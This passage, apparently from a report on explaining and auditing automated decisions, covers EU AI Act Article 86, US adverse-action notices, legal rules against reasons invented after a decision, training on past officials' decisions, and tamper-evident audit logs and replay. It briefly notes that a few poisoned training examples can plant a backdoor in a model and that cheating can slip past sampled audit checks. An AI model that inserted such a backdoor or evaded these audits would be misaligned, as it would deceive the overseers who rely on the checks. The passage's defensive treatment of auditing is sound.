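Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, the only individual right in the Act according to Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out the conditions. The right applies when a deployer has made a decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one used for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

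Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers a decision by a bank employee who considers a recommendation and then follows it. The "main elements of the decision" could also include the employee's own grounds, which would bring the explanation closer to a justification. But the deployer does not have to show that those grounds were good. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person with a claim like CK's would probably still rely on the GDPR.

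The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed many of the Act's dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General date, for provisions without a date of their own | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in products that Annex I covers | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in service | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

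The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. Its later dates cover Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties on data, documentation and logging. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date applies to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left that date unchanged.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applies to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that this list already exists. The transitional rule in Article 111 is harder to answer. Under that rule, "this Regulation", and not just Chapter III, applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Read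 literally, that exempts every Annex III system in use today. In the applicant's favour, the legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, and a bank can tell a customer why it refused a loan without either.

The question is unsettled, and anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 should expect the operator to raise both objections. They may also have trouble finding out that a high-risk system is being used on them, because the deployer's duty to tell them, in Article 26, is one of the postponed duties.

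### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had a narrower and more concrete duty for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, or to say that the applicant can request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

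Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the explanation includes very little justification.

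The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the readable taxi model scored loans, to see how the two methods can give different answers. Compared with all applicants, this applicant lost 0.15 for the home district and 0.06 for the complaint, so the district comes first. Now suppose that those who only just passed lost an average of 0.12 for their home districts, because many came from similar ones, and nothing for complaints. Compared with them, the applicant is 0.03 worse on the district and 0.06 worse on the complaint, so the complaint comes first. A notice could easily list both factors, but in a model with fifty factors, the choice of comparison group may determine which ones the applicant is told about.

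The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a major revision to Regulation B this year but did not change the provision on refusal notices. Its final rule, CFPB (2026), took effect on 21 July and changed the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the bureau had already ruled that lenders remain responsible for the notices when a third party supplies the underwriting model.

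The revision did change what lenders must justify. Disparate impact, or the "effects test", allows a challenge to a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it, and the lender must then justify the practice. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says that the rule expressly eliminates this test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule as a whole guts the bureau's fair lending enforcement. A refused applicant can still learn that their home district counted against them, but can no longer use Regulation B to make the lender justify that factor because it disadvantages a protected group.

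### Reasons invented after the event

The *Chenery* cases began when a utility company reorganised. Its managers bought shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the plan, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, saying that court precedents on managers' duties required the refusal. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not require it. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground the agency had not relied on at the time.

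American courts still apply the rule. All the justices apparently agreed on it in *Calcutt v. FDIC*, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Casemine reports a Fifth Circuit decision that treated the US health department's defence on appeal as a post hoc rationalisation of this kind. According to *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, the rule covers decisions that involve an agency's judgment and discretion, but not those that the law compels. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that even with this limit the rule is too categorical, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible.

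English courts are somewhat more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family who had left Greece asked the council for housing. The council refused, saying it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them there. After the case reached court, an officer swore that the real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home in Greece anyway. The Court of Appeal rejected this evidence and quashed the decision. A public body may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, and occasionally to correct or add to them, but not to replace them. *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001) lists things for courts to check, including whether the new reasons fit the old ones and whether someone may have composed the new ones to defend the decision.

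Judges developed these rules for reasons given by people, so applying them to a model is an analogy. The rules are easiest to apply when the letter cites a serious complaint but the model refused the applicant because of their home district. If the office first thinks of the complaint when it answers the lawsuit, it is supplying a new reason after the decision, as the SEC's lawyers and the Westminster officer did.

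A computed explanation is harder to classify. Suppose that two months after the refusal, the office calculates that the home district took 0.15 off the score. The calculation is late, but it doesn't introduce a new ground. As long as the office has kept the model and the applicant's data, the readable model will give the same figure at any later date. This looks like clarification in the *Ermakov* sense. A test based only on timing would also accept the false letter about the complaint if a program sent it in the same second as the refusal.

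A reason that a person wrote down before a dispute is less likely to have been made up for it, so timing is a useful test of human explanations. With a model, an oversight body can check more directly whether the stated factor changed the score. Timing still matters if the explanation method has adjustable settings, because an office could try several versions after a complaint and submit the most convenient one. The office could avoid suspicion of doing this by fixing the method and its settings before the model decides any cases.

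Courts can also scrutinise reasons that an agency gave on time. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Eidelson describes how the Supreme Court, in cases about immigration and the census, rejected or disfavoured explanations that were invented afterwards, passed the buck by shifting responsibility elsewhere, or were pretexts. By analogy, an office that answers "the model decided" is passing the buck, and the letter about the complaint, though sent on time, is a pretext or at least has the same effect as one.

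Another difficulty is that no officer had grounds for refusing this driver. The office did have reasons for adopting the model, and a court or regulator might review those instead. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers an imaginary rule under which the US Social Security Administration uses a model trained on past human decisions about disability benefits. The model approves the claims most likely to succeed and puts the least likely on a slow track. The note concludes that agencies adopting rules with machine learning could probably satisfy a court with data on the model's design, training and testing, although this would sometimes fail to provide the transparency and accountability that the law is meant to secure. Such data would not give the taxi office a ground for refusing this driver.

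Winning on this point may not get the driver a licence. After the 1943 ruling, the SEC reconsidered the matter, reworked its reasons and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The taxi office could also refuse again, but an officer would first have to open the file and decide whether the complaint was serious enough.

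## What a past decision does and does not record

An officer opened the file in each of the taxi office's 50,000 old cases. Some officers will have phoned a former employer, or compared a complaint with others they had seen that month. The training data records a refusal as 0, whether the officer had to refuse the driver because of a ban or chose to after considering a serious complaint. The label does not show which ground the officer relied on, whether the case was close, or what the officer noticed that is not among the model's features.

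The officers' written reasons, if the developer keeps them too, may not show why the officers decided as they did, because people often misreport their own reasons and offices often write them in stock phrases. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit post about a man who needed a Canadian transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter called his assets "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". A model trained on that sentence might learn that money was the problem, but not how much would have been enough. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Cassandra Fultz says she routinely sees refusals that call the purpose of travel inconsistent with a temporary stay without addressing the applicant's evidence.

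### Merit, leaning and inconsistency

Suppose each officer forms an overall assessment of a file and grants the licence if it comes out above zero. For file $i$ and officer $j$, the assessment might be

$$a_{ij} = m_i + s_i + d_j + e_{ij}$$

$m_i$ is the merit of case $i$, meaning how well the facts meet the licensing rules. $s_i$ is a leaning that all the officers share for or against applicants like this one, such as a habit of distrusting people from one district. $d_j$ is how lenient or strict officer $j$ is compared with colleagues. $e_{ij}$ covers everything else that varies from one reading to the next, such as tiredness or a misread date. The record shows only whether the sum of these four terms was above zero.

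Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with a simpler version of this equation, in which someone measures a person's height several times with a ruler. Each measurement is the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. They contrast this with heights on dating websites, where both men and women tend to add a little and men add more, so averaging any number of profiles would still give the wrong answer.

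Training on many officers' decisions smooths out their personal differences and bad days, but $m_i + s_i$, the driver's merit plus the officers' shared leaning, remains. Suppose a driver from the distrusted district has a merit of 0.3 and the shared leaning is −0.5, giving a sum of −0.2. Most officers will refuse drivers like this one, so the labels will be consistent but mostly wrong, and the model will learn to refuse these drivers too.

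In measurement theory, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), systematic errors are a problem of validity and random errors are a problem of reliability. An officer's strictness is hard to classify because it is systematic across that officer's decisions but random for an applicant whose file could have gone to any officer.

### Giving the same file to two officers

To measure inconsistency, the office can ask a second officer to decide a sample of files again without seeing the original decision. Subtracting one assessment from the other gives

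$$a_{i1} - a_{i2} = (d_1 - d_2) + (e_{i1} - e_{i2})$$

When two officers assess the same file, its merit and any leaning they share are the same in both assessments, so any disagreement must come from differences between the officers or from chance. If both officers distrust the same district, they both refuse, and the office counts the file as an agreement. Officers disagree mostly about close cases, so the results help to identify close files, but they can't show whether a file was close on its merits or because a shared leaning lowered both officers' assessments of a good application.

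Suppose two officers each grant 70% of licences and agree on 870 of 1,000 files. If they decided at random, granting licences at the same rate, they would still agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of files on average. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible: $(0.87 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.69$.

The same 87% agreement between officers could explain the taxi model's mismatches. Suppose the office has a usual view of each file and every officer independently departs from it 7% of the time. Two officers agree when both follow the usual view or both depart from it, which happens in $0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 87\%$ of files. A model that always gave the usual view would match 93% of the recorded decisions, as the taxi model does. All 700 mismatches in the test could then be lapses by officers, though the usual view could still be unfair to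 one district.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters agree. Jacobs and Wallach mention it only in a footnote, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative models, and focus on whether a model gives stable results over time. One of their examples is Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a scoring model gave 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Inter-rater reliability deserves more attention when the raters' decisions are the training data.

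The second officer must also answer the same question as the first. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels for facts from labels for judgments, and warns that automated judgments depend on how people collected the labels. Asking the second officer only whether the file contains a complaint would not test the first officer's decision to refuse.

Detecting a bias that officers share takes evidence other than their agreement with each other. New Canadian Media reports that in 2022 a Canadian parliamentary committee looked into study permits for French-speaking African applicants, whose approval rate had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Two officers with the same bias could have agreed on every refusal. An investigator can use a low approval rate to choose which files to reread, but the rate doesn't prove bias, since one group's applications may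 be weaker.

### Two rules for one record

Even unbiased, consistent labels may not show which rule produced them. Suppose that 4,000 of the 40,000 training files lacked a required document, such as a driving record from another country, and that those 4,000 applicants were also the only ones born abroad. Suppose also that the officers refused all 4,000 and granted everyone else a licence.

| Applicant | Past files | If the rule is "refuse when documents are missing" | If the rule is "refuse when born abroad" |
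|---|---|---|---|
| Documents missing, born abroad | 4,000, all refused | Refuse | Refuse |
| Documents complete, born locally | 36,000, all granted | Grant | Grant |
| Documents complete, born abroad | None | Grant | Refuse |
| Documents missing, born locally | None | Refuse | Grant |

Let $M$ be 1 if documents are missing and $F$ be 1 if the applicant was born abroad. The model's score is $1 - uM - vF$. In every past file $M$ equals $F$, so the score is $1 - (u+v)M$, and any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce every decision exactly. The model follows the documents rule if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and the birthplace rule if $u = 0$ and $v = 1$.

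Now a driver who was born abroad applies and sends in every document. The documents rule gives this driver a score of 1, and the birthplace rule gives 0. The labels don't favour either rule, so the driver's score depends on technical choices that the developer may never have thought of as policy. For example, many training programs penalise large weights by adding a multiple of $u^2 + v^2$ to the error. That pushes both weights towards one half, so the driver scores about 0.5, right at the threshold.

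Testing on the other 10,000 files or collecting ten times as many doesn't help if the files have the same pattern, because both rules will match every decision there too. In real data the two features would rarely overlap perfectly, but they can overlap enough to cause the same problem. If only five of the 10,000 test files had one of the two features without the other, choosing the wrong rule would change the agreement rate by at most 0.05 percentage points.

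In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) found much the same problem in neural networks when they repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon. The experiment uses an invented benefit, with six conditions, for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. For instance, applicants must have reached pension age, and must live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. A program generated the cases and applied the conditions correctly, so the labels contained no human error. But the ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, and checking four of the six classified 98.95% of cases correctly.

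Networks trained on 2,400 of these cases got about 99% of new ones right. The researchers then wrote test cases in which the outcome depended on a single condition. The networks were right 50% to 53% of the time on the age condition and 50% of the time on the distance condition, about the same as guessing. With 50,000 training cases, overall accuracy rose to 99.8%, but accuracy on the two single-condition tests reached only 60% to 67%.

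The researchers got much better results by changing the training cases. In a new set of 50,000, each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, so a network had to learn all six to do well. The simplest network then scored 98.5% on the age test and 97.2% on the distance test. Steging and colleagues could build those cases only because they already knew the conditions. The taxi office has its licensing rules in writing, so it or an oversight body could write similar test files, starting with one for a driver who was born abroad and has every document.

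### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later events might show whether the office was right to license the drivers it did, since it could check how many of them went on to have accidents or serious complaints. It can't check its refusals this way, because the drivers it refused never drove a taxi. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if a judge releases that defendant. A developer who trains on past decisions may not notice the missing outcomes until someone asks whether the decisions were good, because every file contains a decision.

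Say 1,000 applicants had a minor complaint on file. Officers interviewed them all and licensed the 200 who seemed careful, and 10 of those, or 5%, later had a serious accident. That rate would show that the officers were too strict with the other 800 only if the interviews had revealed nothing. If the 800 would have had accidents at a rate of 15%, the rate for the whole group would have been 13%, and the refusals prevented 120 accidents. The office has no record of those prevented accidents, or of the safe drivers among the 800.

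*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) avoids part of this problem. It uses 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm on 443,751 cases, tested it on 110,938 and set aside 203,338 for a final check. Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

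The algorithm predicted failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it, so the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones.

Which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If strict judges are simply less willing to take risks, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions by jailing the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of the extra detentions came from that group. Missing outcomes don't affect this comparison, because it only involves jailing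 more of the people whom lenient judges released, and their outcomes are known.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone. At the same release rate, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%, or the city could jail 41.8% fewer people with no more failures than before. These figures are less certain because they involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. The estimates could be too favourable if judges saw something in the courtroom that isn't in the data, although the results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about this. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with more rigorous methods for evaluations of this kind.

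The researchers in the bail study also trained another algorithm to predict what the judge would do, ignoring what the defendant did afterwards. They then released defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them. This "predicted judge" beat the real judges by a wide margin. It left out the judges' departures from their usual pattern, the $e_{ij}$ term in the taxi equation. Those departures, perhaps caused by a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly made decisions worse.

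That is good evidence for training on past decisions, at least where officials are as erratic as these judges. Such training does not remove a leaning that all the judges share, and the researchers needed data on outcomes to show that the imitation was an improvement. They chose bail because the law bases that decision on a prediction alone. They warn against treating sentencing the same way, since a sentence also depends on factors such as deterrence, retribution and remorse. Taxi licensing is somewhere in between. A driving ban requires no prediction, while a serious complaint calls for a judgment that may include more than the chance of another complaint.

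### What the label is supposed to measure

Nobody can observe directly whether a driver is fit to hold a licence. Social scientists call a quality like fitness a construct, and they measure it through something they can observe. The taxi office uses its officers' decisions to measure fitness. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating such measurements as measures of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree.

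Some models in American healthcare choose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar needs had incurred very different costs because they had unequal access to care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions could be accurate even though costs were a poor measure of need.

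Several of the checks they describe could be applied to the officers' decisions:

| Type of validity | Question about the taxi labels | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the refusals depend on the licensing rules and on nothing else? | Old files, reread against the rules |
| Convergent | Do the decisions agree with another measure of fitness that someone has already validated? | A driving assessment with a good track record |
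| Discriminant | Do the decisions vary with things unrelated to fitness? | Refusal rates by district for drivers with similar records |
| Predictive | Do the decisions go with other things that fitness should affect? | Later accidents, for licensed drivers only |

Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a model with a measure nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS, an American tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts new arrests as new offences. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, and that agreement would hide that some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. The taxi office takes the same risk if it compares its model only with the decisions of the officers who supplied the labels.

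### The loan decisions at Earnest

The past decisions used to train a model may themselves have been arbitrary, as Massachusetts alleged of the student lender Earnest Operations. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations that included training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions", according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. The details come from the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, and are the state's account.

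Earnest's models scored each applicant and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override both recommendations, and Earnest did not routinely record these decisions. The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider and no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter might offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm, whatever the score. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

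Anyone who later trained a model on these loans could not tell whether an approval came from the earlier model or from an underwriter who had overruled it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) write in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that it is unclear whether overrides generally add useful private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. A lender that records its overrides can start to find out from its own repayment data, but according to the state, Earnest could not.

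The recorded reasons were also unreliable. Employees who refused an applicant picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When this model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to determine why the lending model had refused the applicant "without insight as to why". An auditor reading the finished notice could not have known that the employee had guessed the reason.

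Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest launched loans for new students in 2019, and the office alleges that Earnest designed the model for these loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, deleting the default rate from the inputs would not have fully removed its influence, because the old decisions would still reflect it and a new model could partly reconstruct it from other facts about the college.

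Under the settlement, Earnest must keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, and the final decision. It must also document every decision an underwriter makes by judgment, and have a way to check each reason in every refusal notice. These records would let a later developer separate the model's decisions from the underwriters'. Earnest must also keep repayment histories, but these will exist only for people who got a loan.

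### Canada's visa models

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) also learns rules from its officers' decisions, but uses those rules for a narrower job. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) describes three models for visitor visa applications from overseas. The models for China and India date from 2018, and in January 2022 the department updated them and added a third for all other countries. Each model sorts incoming files for officers and approves the eligibility part of some straightforward applications.

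The models are decision trees, according to a review by Canada's National Research Council that Das and colleagues analyse. To build a tree, a program looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the files officers approved from those they refused. It splits the files on that question and repeats the process within each group. If officers approved nearly every file in a group, the answers that define the group can become an if-then rule for approving similar applications. The council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the trees because they are easier to explain.

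IRCC has lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before it uses them, which helps when two rules fit the same past decisions. If a rule relies on birthplace when it should rely on missing documents, a reviewer can see that and object. Reviewers would find it harder to spot a shared bias behind a rule that looks reasonable. For example, IRCC explains that one group it treats as routine includes certain people it has approved to visit in the past ten years. Anyone an officer wrongly refused in that period may therefore miss the faster route, even though the rule seems sensible.

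Refusals make up a fairly small share of the past decisions. If officers approve 90% of applications, a model that approves everyone agrees with them 90% of the time and has learned nothing. The council's review discusses under-sampling, in which developers leave out some of the more common cases. From 90 approvals and 10 refusals, they might keep all the refusals and only 10 approvals. A group of files with a score of 0.5 in the reduced data would then have had an approval rate of 90% in the original data, so an auditor who doesn't know about the missing approvals could badly misjudge how officers used to treat such files.

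The tools cannot refuse anyone, so an officer reviews in full any good application they fail to recognise. That applicant may lose time, and the officer may share any bias in the old decisions. If a tool approves the eligibility of a bad application, an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and can reopen the question of eligibility.

Officers also do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues studied. An officer who saw the analysis might follow it, which would affect both the applicant and the next version of the model, because the new training label would partly reflect the current model's output. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed is less confident about this separation. Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for grounds to refuse once a file has been flagged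 as high-risk, but reported seeing risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

The council endorsed retraining the models every three months. If automatic approvals were added to the training data as officers' decisions, each new model would learn partly from the previous one, and its agreement with the record would rise even though officers had not made those approvals. The approved files that the department sends for full human review help because they supply officers' own decisions on the kind of application that officers would otherwise stop assessing for eligibility.

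## Audit trails and data provenance

A later auditor can tell an automatic approval from an officer's decision only if somebody recorded which was which. Most other facts about a model, such as which version refused a driver or which old files the developer discarded, are also lost unless the office records them at the time. A good way to test these records is replay, in which someone outside the office runs the recorded input through the recorded program and checks whether it produces the recorded output.

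### Replaying one decision

The office should keep the application exactly as it arrived. A preprocessing program turns the form into features for the model, and it might read 03/06/2015 as 6 March when the applicant meant 3 June, or fill in a blank with the average of past applicants. If the office stores only the features, a replay will repeat the mistake and produce the same result as the original run, so it won't reveal the error.

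The office also needs the preprocessing program itself, the exact version of the model, the threshold in force that day and the unrounded score. If an officer overrode the model, the log needs to include the officer's name, the time, the reason and the model's original output. If no officer was involved, the log should record that, because an empty field could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

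For the applicant who scored 0.41 under the readable weighted sum, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 7,204; 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Input as received | Scanned form and complaint record, fingerprint 9c41…e7 |
| Features | Driving ban: none. Complaints: one, minor. Home district: 7. Years of experience: blank on the form, filled in with the average |
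| Preprocessing program | Version 2.3 |
| Model | Version 4.1, fingerprint 5b0d…12 |
| Score | 0.410000 (0.62 − 0.06 − 0.15) |
| Threshold | 0.50, set by the head of licensing on 2 March 2026 |
| Output | Refuse |
| Human involvement | None; no officer opened the file |
| Letter to applicant | Standard refusal, sent 10:43:15 |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint e83a…40 |

Anyone with the model and the preprocessing program can recompute the score. If they get a different score, such as 0.56, the log is wrong or somebody has changed the model or the program. The entry has no line for a licensing rule because no step in the process applied one. The entry would also contradict any later claim by the office that an officer had weighed the complaint.

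### Replaying the training

To repeat the training, the office needs a snapshot of the 40,000 training files as they stood when the model was trained. Running the same database query again may not be enough. If an appeal in 2025 reversed a refusal from 2019, the query now returns a different label. The office should also keep the 10,000 test files and a list of the files the developer removed or corrected, with the reason for each.

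An auditor needs to know which officer decided each file and what instructions the officer had. Developers can easily leave this out because the model can be trained without it. Without the officers' names, nobody can check whether one strict officer produced most of the refusals in a district, and without the instructions, nobody can tell whether a change in 2021 came from the applicants or from new guidance. Some developers record this kind of information in a datasheet, a standard set of questions about why a dataset exists, who collected it, how they cleaned it and what it is unsuitable for. The developer writes the answers, so an auditor still has to check them against the files.

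The remaining items are the code and its settings, the order in which the program read the files, the random seed, and the software and hardware. The order matters because many programs adjust the model's parameters after every small batch of cases. The seed is a number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the parameters' starting values. To resume training partway through, an auditor also needs the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists these items and warns that a copy of the model alone is insufficient.

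An honest replay of the training may still give slightly different parameters, because computers round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends up with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of processor split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that these differences can accumulate over a training run until the original and replayed models behave differently, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

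In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the discrepancies between machines when training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, which makes training slower. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, since different processors can produce different random numbers from the same seed. The order of the data also stays the same however many machines take part. Anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so the researchers rely on many volunteers, who each check some of the steps.

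The taxi office could reproduce its weighted sum much more easily. Usually one set of weights gives the lowest error, so the order of the training data and the random seed hardly matter, and the office could rerun the training in seconds.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

An oversight body may suspect that the office rewrote the log after the complaint. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, called a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

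When the office makes a decision, it joins the log entry to a long random number, called a salt, and computes

$$c = H(\text{entry} \,\|\, \text{salt})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one follows the other. The office gives $c$ to the oversight body and keeps the entry and the salt to itself. If the driver complains, the office hands both over, and the body computes the hash again. A match means that the entry is the one the office had when it made the commitment. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew everything in the entry except a two-decimal score could try all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

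If each new entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, the entries form a chain, and deleting or reordering them breaks every later link. The office can also combine a day's fingerprints in pairs, and repeat this with the results until a single fingerprint, called a Merkle root, remains. It then needs to deposit only the root. With 1,024 entries, ten other fingerprints are enough to check that an entry belongs under the root.

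This works only if someone outside the office holds the deposited value. If the office keeps the only copy, it can rewrite the log and recompute the whole chain in an afternoon. A commitment also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. Xia and colleagues make this point about training records, where sealing prevents later edits but a provider may have submitted false figures to begin with. The taxi office could record a false reason at 10:42 and commit to it at 10:43. It could also leave a decision out of the log, though a receipt that lets each applicant look up their own entry would make the omission harder to hide.

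### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), use commitments to establish procedural regularity, which means that decisions follow "a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". For the taxi office, this would mean fixing the model and threshold before seeing the applicants and then using them on everyone.

The office would first commit to the model. For each applicant, it would then commit to the features and the score, and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces that score from those features. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it, here the model's weights. The abstract of a talk on the same approach, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes logs that let the public verify that all decisions followed the same policy.

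A court or regulator that can inspect the model doesn't need the zero-knowledge part, since it can rerun the cases itself. The proof is more useful when an applicant can't see the model and doesn't trust the office, or when the operator claims a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did in Austria.

Procedural regularity rules out some abuses, such as switching to a stricter model for one driver or redrawing random numbers until the preferred applicant wins, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. A model that takes 0.15 off the score of everyone from district 7 is still procedurally regular. Kroll and colleagues present procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination and compliance with the law, but it doesn't replace the investigation.

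### Proving that a model came from stated data

An office could present a well-documented dataset but have trained its model on different data. An auditor with full access can check this by retraining the model, but sometimes the data are confidential or retraining is too expensive.

One way to save money is to replay only a sample of the steps. If $k$ of $N$ recorded steps would fail the check and the auditor picks $s$ steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

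$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. They try to improve these odds by first checking steps where the recorded error or the size of the update looks unusual. This works well for some kinds of cheating, but skipped updates mostly didn't look unusual in their tests. Donaghy and colleagues argue that sampling is inadequate because a few training examples can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

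Secure hardware offers a different kind of evidence. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a processor that protect a program even from the computer's own operating system. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Training a large model entirely inside such an environment is often impractical, so the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) trains on ordinary hardware, records fingerprints of the intermediate states, and later recomputes parts of the training with the help of secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses attestation to link a model in service to an earlier audit. After an accident, for instance, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the model that passed the audit. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer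 or the cloud company that runs it.

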